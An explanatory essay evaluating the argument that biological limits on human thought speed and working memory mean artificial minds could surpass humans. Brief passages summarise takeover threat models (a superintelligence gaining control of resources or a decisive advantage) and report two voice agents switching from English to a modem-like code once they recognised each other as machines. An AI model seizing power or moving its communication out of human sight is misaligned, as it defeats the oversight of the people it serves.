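# Biological limits on human cognition and the argument that artificial minds could surpass it

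## The argument from biological limits, premise by premise

The argument from biological limits starts from the facts that people think slowly, hold only a few things in mind at once, sleep for about a third of their lives and die within about a century. Its proponents infer that artificial minds, which run on other materials, could surpass human ones. Some go further and predict that artificial minds will replace humans as the leading intelligence, or say that they should.

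The cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) gave one of the shortest versions of the argument in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He wrote that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" organic brains, that human brains may already be close to those limits, and that electronic computers do not share them. He concluded that machines will eventually do so much more thinking than people, on any definition of thinking, that the human share will hardly count. He added that machines may reach insights as far beyond human imagination as string theory is beyond a mouse's. He gave no figures for brains or computers.

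Comparing brains with artificial minds requires some terms from neuroscience and computing. A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes an estimate of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in a human brain. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions or write code. A parameter is one of the numbers in the model that training adjusts, roughly analogous to the strength of a synapse. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A digital mind is any system that does cognitive work in software,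 whether or not it is conscious.

### The five premises

Rees packed several claims into a few sentences, and each can fail on its own. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Biology bounds human cognition.
2. Those bounds are binding: they actually hold back what people achieve.
3. Neither biology nor tools can lift them far enough.
4. Artificial minds need not share them.
5. The limits that machines do have lie higher.

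Therefore artificial minds could surpass human ones.

The "could" in the conclusion is deliberate, because none of the five premises concerns whether anyone knows how to build such a mind or how long it would take. Rees reported guesses ranging from a few decades to centuries.

Hardly anyone disputes that biology limits cognition. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, list familiar examples: people can consciously process very little at a time, cannot do two deliberate tasks at once, and forget much of what they learn. It is harder to say whether these limits are what holds people back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, because every invention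 and theory has had to pass through a human intellect. That shows that human minds are necessary for this development, but not that they limit its pace.

Rees did not fully commit to the premise that neither biology nor tools can help enough, since he allowed that people might merge with computers. If they did, the old limits would hold only for unaided people, and it would become hard to say whether machines had surpassed humans or the reverse.

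Another premise is that machines can escape the limits of brains. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts that silicon can reproduce human thought at a reasonable cost. He points out that the idea that all computers are equivalent assumes unlimited time and memory, and that in real time the material makes a large difference to what a system can do well. He infers that only something close to human tissue will think in a very human way. Even if he is right, that would not refute the premise, because a mind does not have to resemble a human one to escape human limits. Kelly himself expects silicon to produce big, complex minds that are unlike human ones. Kaj Sotala has also catalogued abilities that software has and brains lack, such as copying itself.

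The last premise has to compare machines with brains, because machines have limits too. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on the density, speed, size, heat and internal communication of any information-processing object. Kelly asks why the ceiling on intelligence should not be the human level. It might be, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the highest possible level with an organ that has to fit inside a skull. Korteling and colleagues add that no known physical law prevents a system from having far more computing power and intelligence than a brain. That claim is about what is possible in principle, and in practice energy use may be an obstacle. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, that present-day semiconductors are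 so much less energy-efficient than brains that no superintelligence can emerge from them. Their estimate, even if right, applies only to that technology.

Rees's suggestion that human brains are near their limit is compatible with the claim in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they are well short of the limits of physical possibility. A brain could be close to the best that biological tissue allows and still be far below what physics allows. The argument is strongest if both claims are true.

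### Why succession needs a further premise

Even if all five premises hold, it does not follow that machines will take over, or that they should. A column in The Independent argues that machines will probably achieve dominance because organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits. This argument is missing a step, because one mind can be more capable than another without ruling it. Many academics, for example, are cleverer than the ministers who fund their universities, but they do not govern those ministers.

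Anyone who predicts that artificial minds will take over from humans needs the premise that greater ability brings control. Bostrom supplies it by analogy in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligent machine just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists as a separate premise that such a machine would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. The map has another entry for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's ability does not determine its ultimate aims.

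If that thesis is true, showing that artificial minds would be smarter does not show that they would be better. Anyone who recommends succession also needs a premise about values, for instance that the successors' lives would be worth at least as much as human lives. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio say that whether they would welcome the machines depends on whether the machines are conscious.

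### Binding limits and the gain from removing them

A limit is binding if relaxing it alone would let a person do more. Many real limits are not binding. For example, people cannot hear most bats' calls, but hearing them would not help mathematicians prove more theorems.

The gain from removal is how many times more a mind could do if one limit vanished and nothing else changed. Suppose a biologist spends 100 days on a project, with 40 days spent waiting for cells to grow, 30 reading, 20 thinking and 10 writing. If thinking took no time, the project would take 80 days, so the gain from removal would be 100/80, or 1.25. For reading, it would be 100/70, or about 1.43. When a limit accounts for a share *f* of the total time, the gain is 1/(1 − *f*). If the biologist thought a million times faster instead of instantly, the gain would be lower than 1.25 by less than a millionth.

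Removing two limits together yields a gain larger than the product of their separate gains. Without reading or thinking time, the project takes 50 days, a gain of 2, whereas multiplying 1.25 by 1.43 gives about 1.79. But even without reading, thinking or writing time, the cells still need 40 days, so the gain can't exceed 2.5.

Kelly points to this cap when he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He grants that AI could speed up science. How much his criticism matters depends on the field. A pure mathematician's work is nearly all thinking, so *f* is close to 1 and the possible gain is huge (100-fold at *f* = 0.99), while someone running a ten-year drug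 trial has much less to gain. The formula also holds the number of experiments fixed, which can understate the gain from better thinking, since a better biologist might need only half as many cell cultures.

One limit can also mask the effect of another. Imagine a laboratory whose staff think up twelve good hypotheses a month but can test only three. Better thinking alone would not raise output, so the gain from removing the limit on thinking is 1. Unlimited testing would raise output to twelve, a gain of 4, and thinking would then be the binding limit. Gains measured by removing one limit at a time can therefore understate what a mind free of several limits would achieve, and the argument's proponents envision machines that are free of several at once.

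A scientific community can get past some of the limits of its individual members, because it divides up the reading and retains knowledge after a member dies. But communities have their own problems. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what their colleagues produce. Others reply that earlier generations took the easy discoveries, and one describes how experiments on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, became much harder within a few years of the first simple measurements. The claimed size of the decline deserves little weight because it comes from a forum comment. But the disagreement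 matters, because if science is limited mainly by organisation, cleverer individuals will help less than the facts about individual brains suggest.

The origin of a limit also matters. Some limits come from physics and apply to every mind. No signal can travel faster than light, for example. Others come from evolutionary history. Korteling and colleagues point out that nervous systems have been evolving for perception, movement and survival for more than a billion years, while reasoning and calculation are probably less than 100,000 years old and developed from the older machinery. They trace some errors of judgement to this history. In lateral inhibition, for example, active neurons damp their neighbours' activity. This exaggerates contrasts, which helps an animal to perceive and move but can distort a judgement that depends on weighing evidence exactly. Rees's chemical and metabolic limits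 fall between these two kinds, because physics sets them, but only for brains made of living tissue.

The argument is best supported by limits that come from living tissue itself. If a limit is an accident of evolution, engineers can leave it out of a machine, but perhaps biologists could also remove it from people, and then the claim that biology cannot overcome its own limits looks weaker. Korteling and colleagues, however, doubt that training can do much about ingrained biases. If a limit comes from physics in general, biologists cannot remove it, but it also applies to machines. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how many of the familiar human limits come from the tissue.

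### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's third chapter distinguishes three ways in which a mind could exceed human ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks in a better way, so it can do tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's comparison for this last form as the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive ability.

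Each form of superintelligence would help the biologist in the invented example differently. A speed superintelligence could shorten the project to 40 days at best, and those days would seem very long to it. A collective superintelligence could run ten projects at once if it had the laboratory space, but each would still have to wait for its cells to grow. A quality superintelligence might see that a different experiment, using cells that grow in a week, would settle the question.

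Greater speed is more versatile than greater numbers. In the reading-group notes' example, someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner. A group has to split the task, and its members have to communicate. The notes conclude that a speed superintelligence could do at least as well at anything as a comparable collective. They consider a possible exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, but set it aside on the grounds that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

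Bostrom allows that each form of superintelligence is best at different tasks, which he calls a difference in direct reach. He holds that their indirect reach is the same, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds this an odd conclusion to draw about intelligence that is merely faster. He has a point, since speeding up Rees's mouse would not enable it to understand string theory. Bostrom's claim is plausible only if human thought, given enough time, is already good enough to design something better than itself. Human engineers may well be capable of this, but the definition of a speed superintelligence does not guarantee that they are.

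### What "surpass" means if intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, as talk of one surpassing another suggests. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that no scientific evidence supports any ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. He sees intelligence as a combination of many abilities and considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

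Kelly also argues from engineering trade-offs that a general-purpose mind will lose to a specialised one at the specialist's own job, because nobody can optimise everything at once. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outrun and outlift every human being, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects that artificial minds will likewise exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single one will exceed people in all of them.

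The best-known kind of reply to Kelly is that intelligence does have many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball as an example. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so it makes perfect sense to call such a player better at centre field.

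Suppose each mind has a score on each dimension of intelligence, and A surpasses B when all of A's scores are higher. Many pairs, perhaps including the parrot and the octopus, will then have no order, but others will. Kelly shows that minds can't all be ranked in a single line by intelligence, but some minds could still be ahead of others on every dimension. This does become rarer as dimensions are added. If there were ten dimensions and each comparison were an independent coin toss, A would win all ten about once in a thousand tries. But engineers don't have to leave the scores to chance, because they can see which ones are lagging and work on those.

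Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) made fun of the "meaningless" objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a few weeks before Kelly's essay came out. Their paper, dated 1 April, purports to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They argue that "larger" could mean taller, heavier, greater in volume, or higher in the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Because there are infinitely many possible measures, they conclude that the prediction of larger machines isn't even wrong. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed people in one narrow dimension.

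The joke's analogy with size has a weakness. Height, weight and volume mostly rise together, but cognitive skills might not. Among people, these skills do correlate to a degree, and psychologists call the common element *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for a large part of the differences in performance on nearly every intelligence test. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed to the psychologist Steven Pinker the question of whether *g* might still make sense well above the highest human level. It might, but *g* describes how people differ from one another. The pattern need not carry over to machines, since a calculator can beat everybody at arithmetic without being able to read a sentence.

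A reader of the Princeton post found a different gap in the reply. People mostly agree on which skills make a centre fielder, but nobody has an equally good list for intelligence. One way around this is to score tasks instead of mental faculties. Korteling and colleagues define intelligence as the capacity to realise complex goals, so one can ask, task by task, whether a machine does better than people. "Surpass" then means doing better than people at each task that matters, by any method. It matters little whether one program or a collection of specialised ones does all this, so Kelly's argument about trade-offs, which concerns what a single machine can do, loses most of its force. People can still disagree about which tasks matter.

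Definitions of superintelligence differ on how complete the superiority must be. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good required that a superintelligent machine "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) interprets this as every intellectual domain and every human being, so a machine would not qualify if people kept up in even one domain. The paper adds that relying on such a holdout will become harder to defend as machines take one domain after another. Bostrom requires only great superiority in virtually all areas. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a machine could be dangerous with much less, because strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, as relatively small advantages in technology and planning were for the Spanish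 conquistadors. That claim is about power, and one can accept it while thinking that machines will remain worse than people at many things. The Princeton post predicts such a mixed period, perhaps a long one, in which machines pass people in one dimension after another and no single date marks the crossing.

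## How fast people think

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. This figure measures information throughput, the rate at which a person's choices determine the outcome of a task. Choosing among about a thousand equally likely options takes 10 bits, so a typist working at 10 bits per second picks one of roughly a thousand possible strings of letters every second. Only differences that matter to the task count. Striking a key a millisecond late or blinking between words doesn't change the text, so it doesn't affect the typist's throughput.

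### How the estimate works

An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. A letter picked at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, on average, for a reader who has seen the text before it. Counting 5 characters to a word, the sum is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability. Most people type more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

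Typing may only show how fast fingers can move, so Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people take in information without moving much. In speed cards, a memory sport, competitors study a shuffled deck and then recall its order. The 52 cards have 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so the order contains about 226 bits of information. The record holder in 2018 studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Recall starts five minutes after the deck first appears, so competitors can't rely on a fleeting impression of the cards.

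On one record-breaking attempt, Tommy Cherry inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded in just over seven. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second during the inspection. If his hands had been the bottleneck, the inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the total time.

Zheng and Meister's full list mixes laboratory experiments with sporting records and runs from about 5 to about 50:

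| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
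| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

Estimates of how fast people think depend partly on how one counts information. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech does not account for much of the redundancy in language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) used language models to predict the text of English audiobooks. The better a model predicts the next word, the fewer bits a listener needs to identify it. A small model gave a rate of about 27 bits per second, and one with 3 billion parameters gave about 25. No model predicts perfectly, so the true rate for those recordings must be lower.

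Kamper's result also suggests that the estimate of the typist's rate may be too low. The audiobook readers speak about 2.7 words a second, so 25 bits per second is roughly 9 bits a word, whereas Zheng and Meister assume 5 for the typist. At 9 bits a word, the typist's rate would be 18 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the capacity of the brain's high-level control. The figure of "about 10" is best read as somewhere between 3 and 50 bits per second, depending on the task and the method.

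### The gap between the senses and behaviour

Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what reaches the senses. A cone, a cell the eye uses to see colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 bits per second for behaviour, so sensory input is 100 million times greater. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister complains that psychologists' usual theories of attention explain effects of only about a factor of two.

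The ratio shrinks if the input is measured as it leaves the eye. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for what the human retina sends to the brain, which would cut the ratio to a million. Circuits inside the eye discard most of the signal before anything like thinking begins.

The comparison is also odd because the input figure counts everything the cones can distinguish, while the output figure counts only what matters to a task. A guard watching a security camera, for example, receives millions of bits per second and has to decide whether to call the police. The gap between the two figures shows how much the guard ignores, but it is a poor measure of how quickly the guard thinks.

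### Why deliberate thought is slow

Zheng and Meister think the serial nature of deliberate thought explains much of the puzzle, since people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. The eye processes a million points of an image at once. But when two tasks compete for attention, people put off the second until they have dealt with the first, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. At a party, people can follow one conversation through the noise but not ten.

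Serial thought would not explain the whole gap. Meister says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that having 1,000 thoughts in parallel would narrow it, but a ratio of 100 million would only fall to 100,000. Serial thought itself also needs an explanation.

Zheng and Meister doubt the common explanation that people think slowly because the brain lacks the resources to do more, since nobody has identified the scarce resource. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is about the rate at which a whole person thinks. One simulated circuit makes simple perceptual decisions with 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which takes part in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister also reject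 the idea that neurons are so noisy that the brain must average over huge numbers of them, because a single neuron in a monkey's brain can sometimes distinguish two images as well as the monkey can.

Zheng and Meister's evolutionary explanation starts with the first nervous systems, which probably steered small animals towards food. Such an animal could move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for several plans at once. Human thought may have inherited this design. Memory champions, for instance, often memorise a list by imagining a walk past its items. They also suggest that the prefrontal cortex needs so many neurons because it keeps switching tasks. A driver looks at the road, the mirror and the speedometer within a few seconds, and each glance requires the brain to extract different information. Both ideas are speculative, and the second still needs experiments with people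 or animals that change tasks as quickly as drivers do.

If the evolutionary explanation is right, it is a problem for Rees's version of the argument from biological limits, which is based on chemistry and metabolism. The retina is also made of living cells, yet it processes information in parallel at enormous rates. The slowness of deliberate thought would then be an accident of evolution rather than a limit of living tissue, and biologists might in principle remove it. However, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspects that no amount of neural engineering may overcome this slowness.

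### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that unconscious control of movement carries far more than 10 bits per second. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate omits the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture takes 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This assumes 14 joints, each with 10 possible positions (3.32 bits), recorded 10 times a second. The true number could be lower, because the estimate treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely at each moment, whereas real movements are smooth and joints move together. It could also be higher, because 10 positions is very few for a shoulder. Still,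 it's hard to see how keeping one's balance on a rocky path could take only 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a way for the brain to take in and keep information. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which altered the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about 2 bits, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles they saw. That may be right, but it doesn't address a complaint about controlling limbs from moment to moment. They do exclude most of this control by definition, since they count a movement only where it changes the outcome of the task. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and calls that part of the argument "pretty airtight".

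Even for conscious tasks, throughput is a poor measure of how much someone is thinking. Suppose a chess player spends twenty minutes choosing among 30 legal moves. The choice conveys about 5 bits of information, or 0.004 bits per second, which makes the player over two thousand times slower than a typist. Yet nobody would say the typist is thinking more. Throughput counts only the chosen move and leaves out all the lines the player examined and rejected.

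A rate of 10 bits per second rarely limits intellectual work. An expert typist could type a book of 100,000 words in 14 hours, but most authors take months or years to write one, so typing faster would save them very little time. Having to consider possibilities slowly and one at a time is more likely to limit them, and nobody has a good measure of that in bits.

### Would a direct link to the brain help?

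Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink puts electrodes into people's brains, has complained that humans have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, might remove that problem. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate with the computer at only about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They suggest that people feel their inner life is much faster than their speech because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second and mistakes that range of possibilities for thinking them all at once.

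*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) argues against the idea that more electrodes would make people think faster. More electrodes record more brain activity, and software can decode some of it, but a decoded signal may not be something the person means to say. A speech implant has to separate the words its user is trying to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. Beyond some point, extra electrodes don't add speed, because the device must wait for the user to form an intention and confirm it.

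Jiang also points out that mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but keep very similar rhythms. The speed of muscles may be the reason, because a brain has to send commands at a pace the body can use. Intentions that ran thousands of times faster than the body would have been useless to any animal. This is suggestive, but Jiang concedes that the rate of any hidden stream of plans or ideas is an open empirical question.

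Existing devices can't settle Jiang's claim, because they are slower than ordinary hands and voices. An implant that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the expert typist's rate. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports less than 0.5 bits per second for Brainfingers, a system worn on the forehead, and roughly 5 to 6 for the mouse. To test the claim, researchers would need an interface that is clearly faster than speech and then see whether its users could keep up.

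More electrodes can still reduce errors, even when a command contains very little information, because its signal is spread thinly through noisy brain activity. They can also give a paralysed person continuous control of a robotic arm instead of only a choice between "left" and "right". This restores abilities that other people already have, but whether more electrodes could take anyone far beyond those abilities is a separate question.

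### Neurons and processors

Comparisons between human and machine speed often begin with the components. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom contrasts neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion ticks of an internal clock per second, which is ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at close to the speed of light.

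A great many of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, which is one reason not to conclude that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on making machines more humanlike, reports Bostrom's upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain. Matching that limit would take 50 million circuits, each performing one operation per tick at 2 gigahertz.

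Speed also depends on how many steps a task takes. People can process a complex image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a few dozen neurons to fire one after another, so the brain must do an enormous amount at each step. AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising photographs, needs roughly 700 million multiplications per picture. A processor that did one multiplication per tick at 2 gigahertz would take about a third of a second, longer than a person takes, despite its faster clock. Modern chips are faster than people because they do thousands of multiplications at once, so much of their speed comes from copying the brain's parallelism.

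### A language model at the typist's task

The typist's measure allows a comparison of whole systems. Output speeds vary between language models and between the services that run them, so take 100 tokens a second purely as a round number. A token of English averages about 4 characters. At 1 bit per character, the model produces

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

which is 40 times the typist's rate. A chip running at 2 gigahertz ticks 20 million times for each of those tokens. Most of the ten-million-fold advantage in clock rate has gone into the work of choosing each token, and a 40-fold advantage in output remains. A service ten times faster would have a 400-fold advantage.

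This comparison doesn't show that the model thinks 40 times as fast as a person. The typist copies an existing text, a task that doesn't require thinking. When a model composes its own answer, the calculation counts false sentences the same as true ones. Many models also write out long workings before they answer. At this speed, ten thousand tokens of working would take 100 seconds, so a person who saw the solution at once would finish first.

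Language models have a bottleneck similar to the human one. They can read the tokens of a question in parallel, but they normally write one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. But they don't have to communicate with one another at human speed. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to a code of modem-like sounds after establishing that both were machines.

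Zheng and Meister expect future roads to suit machines that think at thousands of bits per second. They also say machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years. That claim goes well beyond their evidence. More computing power makes a given program faster, but whether it leads to a better program depends on how engineers use it.

### The fast dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised the same doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, and it seems safe to say that the dog still couldn't prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly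 rewired it first.

The example of the fast dog is persuasive because dogs aren't held back by a lack of time. A ten-year-old dog is no closer to proving theorems than a two-year-old one. Extra time often does let people solve a problem. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof. At a million times normal speed, seven years of thought would take less than four minutes. The example is an objection to inferring intelligence from clock rates or tokens per second without considering what kind of mind is running, but not to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which starts from a human mind.

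Speed can also make up for some lack of quality, because a fast mind can try many answers and keep the best, provided it can tell which one is best. A thief with time to try every combination will open a safe, because the door opens when the combination is right. For language models, extra speed should therefore help most in fields such as programming and formal mathematics, where software can check many of the answers. It should help much less with explaining the causes of a war, where judging an answer may be as hard as thinking of it.

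## How much people can hold in mind and remember

Anyone who tries many answers to a problem has to remember which ones failed. People use two kinds of memory for this. Working memory holds the few items a person is currently using, such as the intermediate results of a sum. Long-term memory keeps facts, events and skills for years, once a process called consolidation has made new memories last. The two have very different limits, so someone who remembers thousands of faces can still lose track of a long sum.

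### Seven items or four

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) gives the best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing a list once. People can also sort simple sensations, such as tones, into about seven categories, and tell at a glance, without error, how many dots they see when there are no more than five or six. Miller suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence.

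Miller was more interested in whether memory is limited by the amount of information or the number of items. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If the limit were a fixed amount of information, people who could remember seven digits, or about 23 bits, should manage only two or three words. In an experiment that Miller described, people remembered about five words, or 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits, which carry 1 bit each. From binary digits to words, the number of items fell by less than half while the amount of information rose more than fivefold. Miller concluded that people can hold a roughly fixed number of chunks, however much information each one contains. A chunk is a group of elements that a person remembers as one item because they have learned it as a unit.

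Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit at about four chunks. In one of his examples, a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters. People can also group or silently repeat the digits in an ordinary digit test, so someone who recalls seven digits may be holding fewer than seven chunks. Cowan therefore collected experiments that made both grouping and rehearsal difficult. In some, people saw a large array of symbols too briefly to rehearse it. In others, they had to keep repeating one word while the list appeared. On average, people held between three and five chunks in these experiments.

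Cowan also lists seven opposing views. Some psychologists think that items fade with time instead of crowding one another out, and others think that people have separate limits for different kinds of material. These views are hard to test against each other in experiments, because apparent fading could always be interference from newer items. The dispute is mostly about what causes the limit rather than whether there is one, since nobody without special training can repeat thirty random letters after hearing them once.

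A person who can hold four items in mind may still be unable to work out how they affect one another. Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?*, using graphs of statistical interactions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure more in women than in men. This is a two-way interaction between the drug and sex, and seeing it means comparing the drop in women with the drop in men. If the difference between those drops is larger among smokers, the interaction is three-way. Each added variable doubles the number of conditions to compare, from 4 in a two-way interaction to 32 in a five-way one. The researchers chose this task because people have to consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better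 than chance on a five-way interaction.

This is some of the best evidence that working memory is a binding limit, because the participants had the graphs in front of them and failed even though they only had to relate the data, not remember it. A person could merge two variables into one, for instance by treating old smokers as "high-risk patients", but would then lose sight of how age and smoking interact. Scientists can get around the problem by writing an equation and letting a computer fit it, but someone still has to think of the equation.

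### How chunking stretches the limit

People can hold more information by packing more of it into each chunk. Miller describes how Sidney Smith did this with binary digits by giving each group of three a new name, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. Smith could remember 12 names, which stood for 36 binary digits, and with longer groups he reached about 40 digits. Volunteers who studied such schemes for only five or ten minutes gained less than Miller and Smith expected, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

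In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980), co-author Steve Faloon was the subject, and he raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes the training. An experimenter read out one digit per second and Faloon repeated the list in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got it right and one digit shorter if he got it wrong. On the fourth day, with a span of 8 or 9, he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth he passed 10, because he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. The digits 896 can't be a running time, so he remembered them as the age of a very old man, 89.6. His span eventually reached 82.

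Faloon also had to recall the groups in the right order. He arranged them into larger groups, and later those into still larger ones, which gave him a way to find each group again. Another volunteer learned to turn digits into dates and times of day but never built such a hierarchy. She stalled at about 18 digits, or four groups, and quit after about 100 hours. Four groups is what Cowan's estimate would predict for someone who had to hold them all in working memory.

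Practice didn't enlarge Faloon's working memory. He almost always grouped digits in threes or fours, and his span for letters never improved. In one experiment, he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and recalling it, which stopped him from rehearsing the digits. He lost only the last group, because the others were already in long-term memory. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four units in short-term memory, however much they practise.

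Their findings cast doubt on attempts to measure working memory from the feats of memory champions. A forum post, *One Minute Every Moment*, infers that Andrea Muzii's working memory holds at least 2,016 bits because he memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. If Muzii remembers digits roughly as Faloon did, most of those bits were in long-term memory, and the feat shows how fast he can learn. His rate was about 7 bits per second, well within the range of estimates of human throughput.

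Many experts have learned to do something similar without setting out to train their memories. Chess masters who look at a position for 5 to 10 seconds can reconstruct it almost perfectly, whereas novices can place only three or four pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, masters do about as badly as everyone else. In another experiment, the most experienced programmers recalled about 18 lines of a short program, but only 6 when the lines were scrambled, hardly more than beginners did. Chase and Ericsson note that expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming message in Morse code.

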